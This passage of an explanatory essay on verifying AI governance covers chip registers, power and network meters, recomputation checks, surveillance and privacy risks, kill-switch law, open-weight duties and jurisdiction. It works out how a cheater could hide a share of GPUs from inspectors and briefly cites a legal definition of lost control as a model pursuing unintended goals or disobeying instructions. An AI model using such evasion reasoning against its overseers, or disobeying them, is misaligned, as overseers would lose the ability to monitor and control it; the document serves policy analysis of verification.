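An audit of legal compliance is limited by what the law requires. An Illinois auditor might confirm that a company did everything its published safety framework promised without asking how many copies of the model exist. A legislature that wanted auditors to count copies would first have to require developers to count them.

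### Three tests of a declaration

States that sign an AI agreement can't assume, as a company's auditor usually can, that the other side won't build a secret data centre to deceive them. If one state declares that a certain data centre is used only to answer customers' questions with an approved model, its rival has to test three things.

- **Accuracy:** did the declared machines do the declared work?
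- **Adherence to policy:** does that work obey the agreement?
- **Completeness:** has the other state declared everything?

An inspector can test accuracy by recomputing a random sample of the recorded answers. To test adherence, the inspector has to examine the model, which its owner may regard as a state secret. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose putting narrow-purpose checking hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides have verified. The separate centre could run checks on secret material while keeping it private.

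Completeness is the hardest requirement to verify, because it means showing that something doesn't exist. In the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, a hidden 1% of the GPUs reached 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. How much this matters depends on the limit in the agreement. The table also uses 10²⁵, above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and 10²⁶, California's threshold.

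| Hidden share | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (10 GPUs) | 3.2 years | 32 years | 317 years |
| 1% (100 GPUs) | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10% (1,000 GPUs) | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |

An inspector who only cares about the highest limit can tolerate a hidden 1%, but at the lowest limit even 0.1% would be a worry over a few years. These times are for training, and a cheater who already has a trained model that needs eight GPUs per copy could start running twelve copies on the hidden 1% the same day.

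### Finding the hidden one per cent

A register listing each chip's owner and location would let inspectors choose chips to check at random. If 100 of the 10,000 GPUs were missing or doing undeclared work, and an inspector could tell by examining them, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 100. Inspectors can't sample chips that aren't on the register, so it would have to record chips from the factory onward and account for those sold before it existed. The closest working example described so far is Google's registry, which covers only Google's own cloud.

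Power meters can also help, but their usefulness depends heavily on where they are. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the data centre's GPUs draw up to 7 megawatts in total, and the hidden hundred draw up to 70 kilowatts. If the total normally varies by a tenth as customers come and go, that variation is ten times larger than the hidden load. A meter on each rack would do better because it would show supposedly idle GPUs working hard, but it still couldn't distinguish permitted work from forbidden work that uses the same power.

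Network meters are better at detecting training than at detecting running copies. Training across many GPUs normally moves huge amounts of data between them, but a copy that writes 100 tokens a second sends out only a few hundred bytes a second. A cap on outgoing traffic, which helps against the theft of weights, would barely affect someone running a hidden model.

Recomputation is the most tested method, including in experiments by Karvonen and colleagues and by Rinberg and colleagues. Those experiments checked models' answers, mostly from open-weight models far smaller than the largest ones, but not large training runs. They tested whether the declared work was accurate, not whether it was complete. An inspector could extend the method by calculating how long the declared work should have taken and asking about the remaining hours. But real systems lose a lot of time waiting for data, so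 a cheat could blame a missing 1% on inefficiency.

None of these methods seems to have had a public trial in a working data centre whose owner was trying to cheat. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss. The estimate is encouraging, but it's a forecast about hardware that someone still has to build and install.

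For undeclared buildings, states would have to fall back on satellites and spies. Harack and colleagues think such methods can give a rough picture of a rival's investment in chips and power. A site drawing hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide, but satellites are unlikely to detect a hundred GPUs in the basement of an office block, which use about as much power as a few dozen homes.

### Surveillance

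Gloria Z considers the loss of personal privacy, whether for the sake of AI governance or under its guise, one of the worst ways such governance could fail. Filters and monitoring rules could become a system for reading everyone's conversations. She proposes enforcing the rules inside attested hardware, so that an inspector could check that every request passes through the required filters and logging software without collecting users' messages.

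A filter can block a dangerous request without knowing who sent it, so filtering is a good way to prevent misuse. It is a less complete answer for attribution, because an investigator who wants to find the sender afterwards needs a record of the request. Encrypting these records and requiring a court order to open them would reduce the danger of keeping them, but they would still be a tempting target, and a future government could change the rules for opening them.

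The EU code's register of copies poses almost none of these problems, since it concerns a company's own files. Customer checks at cloud firms pose more, and compulsory IDs for every agent would pose the most. It makes sense to start with the measures that pose the fewest problems, which include some of the most useful ones.

### Concentrated power

A government with the power to shut down AI systems could use it against systems it dislikes. The AI Kill Switch Act defines lost control broadly, to include a model pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, for example by disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context". That could describe many ordinary malfunctions. A shutdown order must be proportionate and a court can review it, but the system might stay off during the review. Requiring a judge's approval within a day or two would be a simple improvement.

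Rules can also concentrate power in large companies, which can pay for auditors, secure hardware and a compliance department that a new competitor may not be able to afford. The $500 million revenue thresholds avoid most of this problem by exempting small firms, but they also exempt any small firm that builds something dangerous. According to SB 53's preamble, smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

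### Open-weight developers

A duty to know where every copy is would amount to a ban on publishing weights, because nobody who publishes them can comply. The EU code avoids this by ending its security duties at publication. That is fair to developers, but the duties then end just as the number of copies starts to grow.

Duties that a publisher can finish before release seem more reasonable. The publisher could sign the files, publish their hashes, name the parent models and have outsiders test for serious dangers. Apart from the testing, these steps cost little compared with training. They would make later copies easier to recognise, but not easier to find or stop.

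### Moving abroad

The RAISE Act covers frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate even partly in New York, so a company that moved its head office abroad but kept its New York customers would still be covered. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because the big developers do business in all three states.

This works on companies that want American customers. A fraudster with a downloaded model can rent a server in a country that doesn't require providers to check who their customers are, and the victim's government may be able to do little more than request help. Restricting the supply of advanced chips gives governments more leverage over foreign data centres, but it does much less to control small models, which run on hardware that is already widely available.

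### Large data centres or every copy

A regime limited to large data centres would have a manageable number of sites to watch. Most of these sites have known owners, and they use too much power to hide easily. The regime could cover the biggest training runs and the services that most people use without regulating home computers. An order to stop would reach someone able to carry it out.

It would miss the fraudster's rented server, the contractor's copy of release 3, and the many private machines that the Ollama scan could find only when their owners had exposed them to the internet. Reaching those would mean controlling what people run on their own computers. Such controls might not work even if voters accepted them. Harack and colleagues consider detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive uses such as weapons extremely hard to verify, and a determined owner of a private computer could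 disconnect it.

The data-centre regime looks clearly worth building first. Police and courts can still handle most of the damage somebody can do with a small model one case at a time, without a list of every copy. But this argument depends on the most dangerous models continuing to need a lot of hardware, which may not last. If the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 3×10²² after five years. The hidden hundred GPUs could train it in under four days, and a single GPU could do it in about a year.
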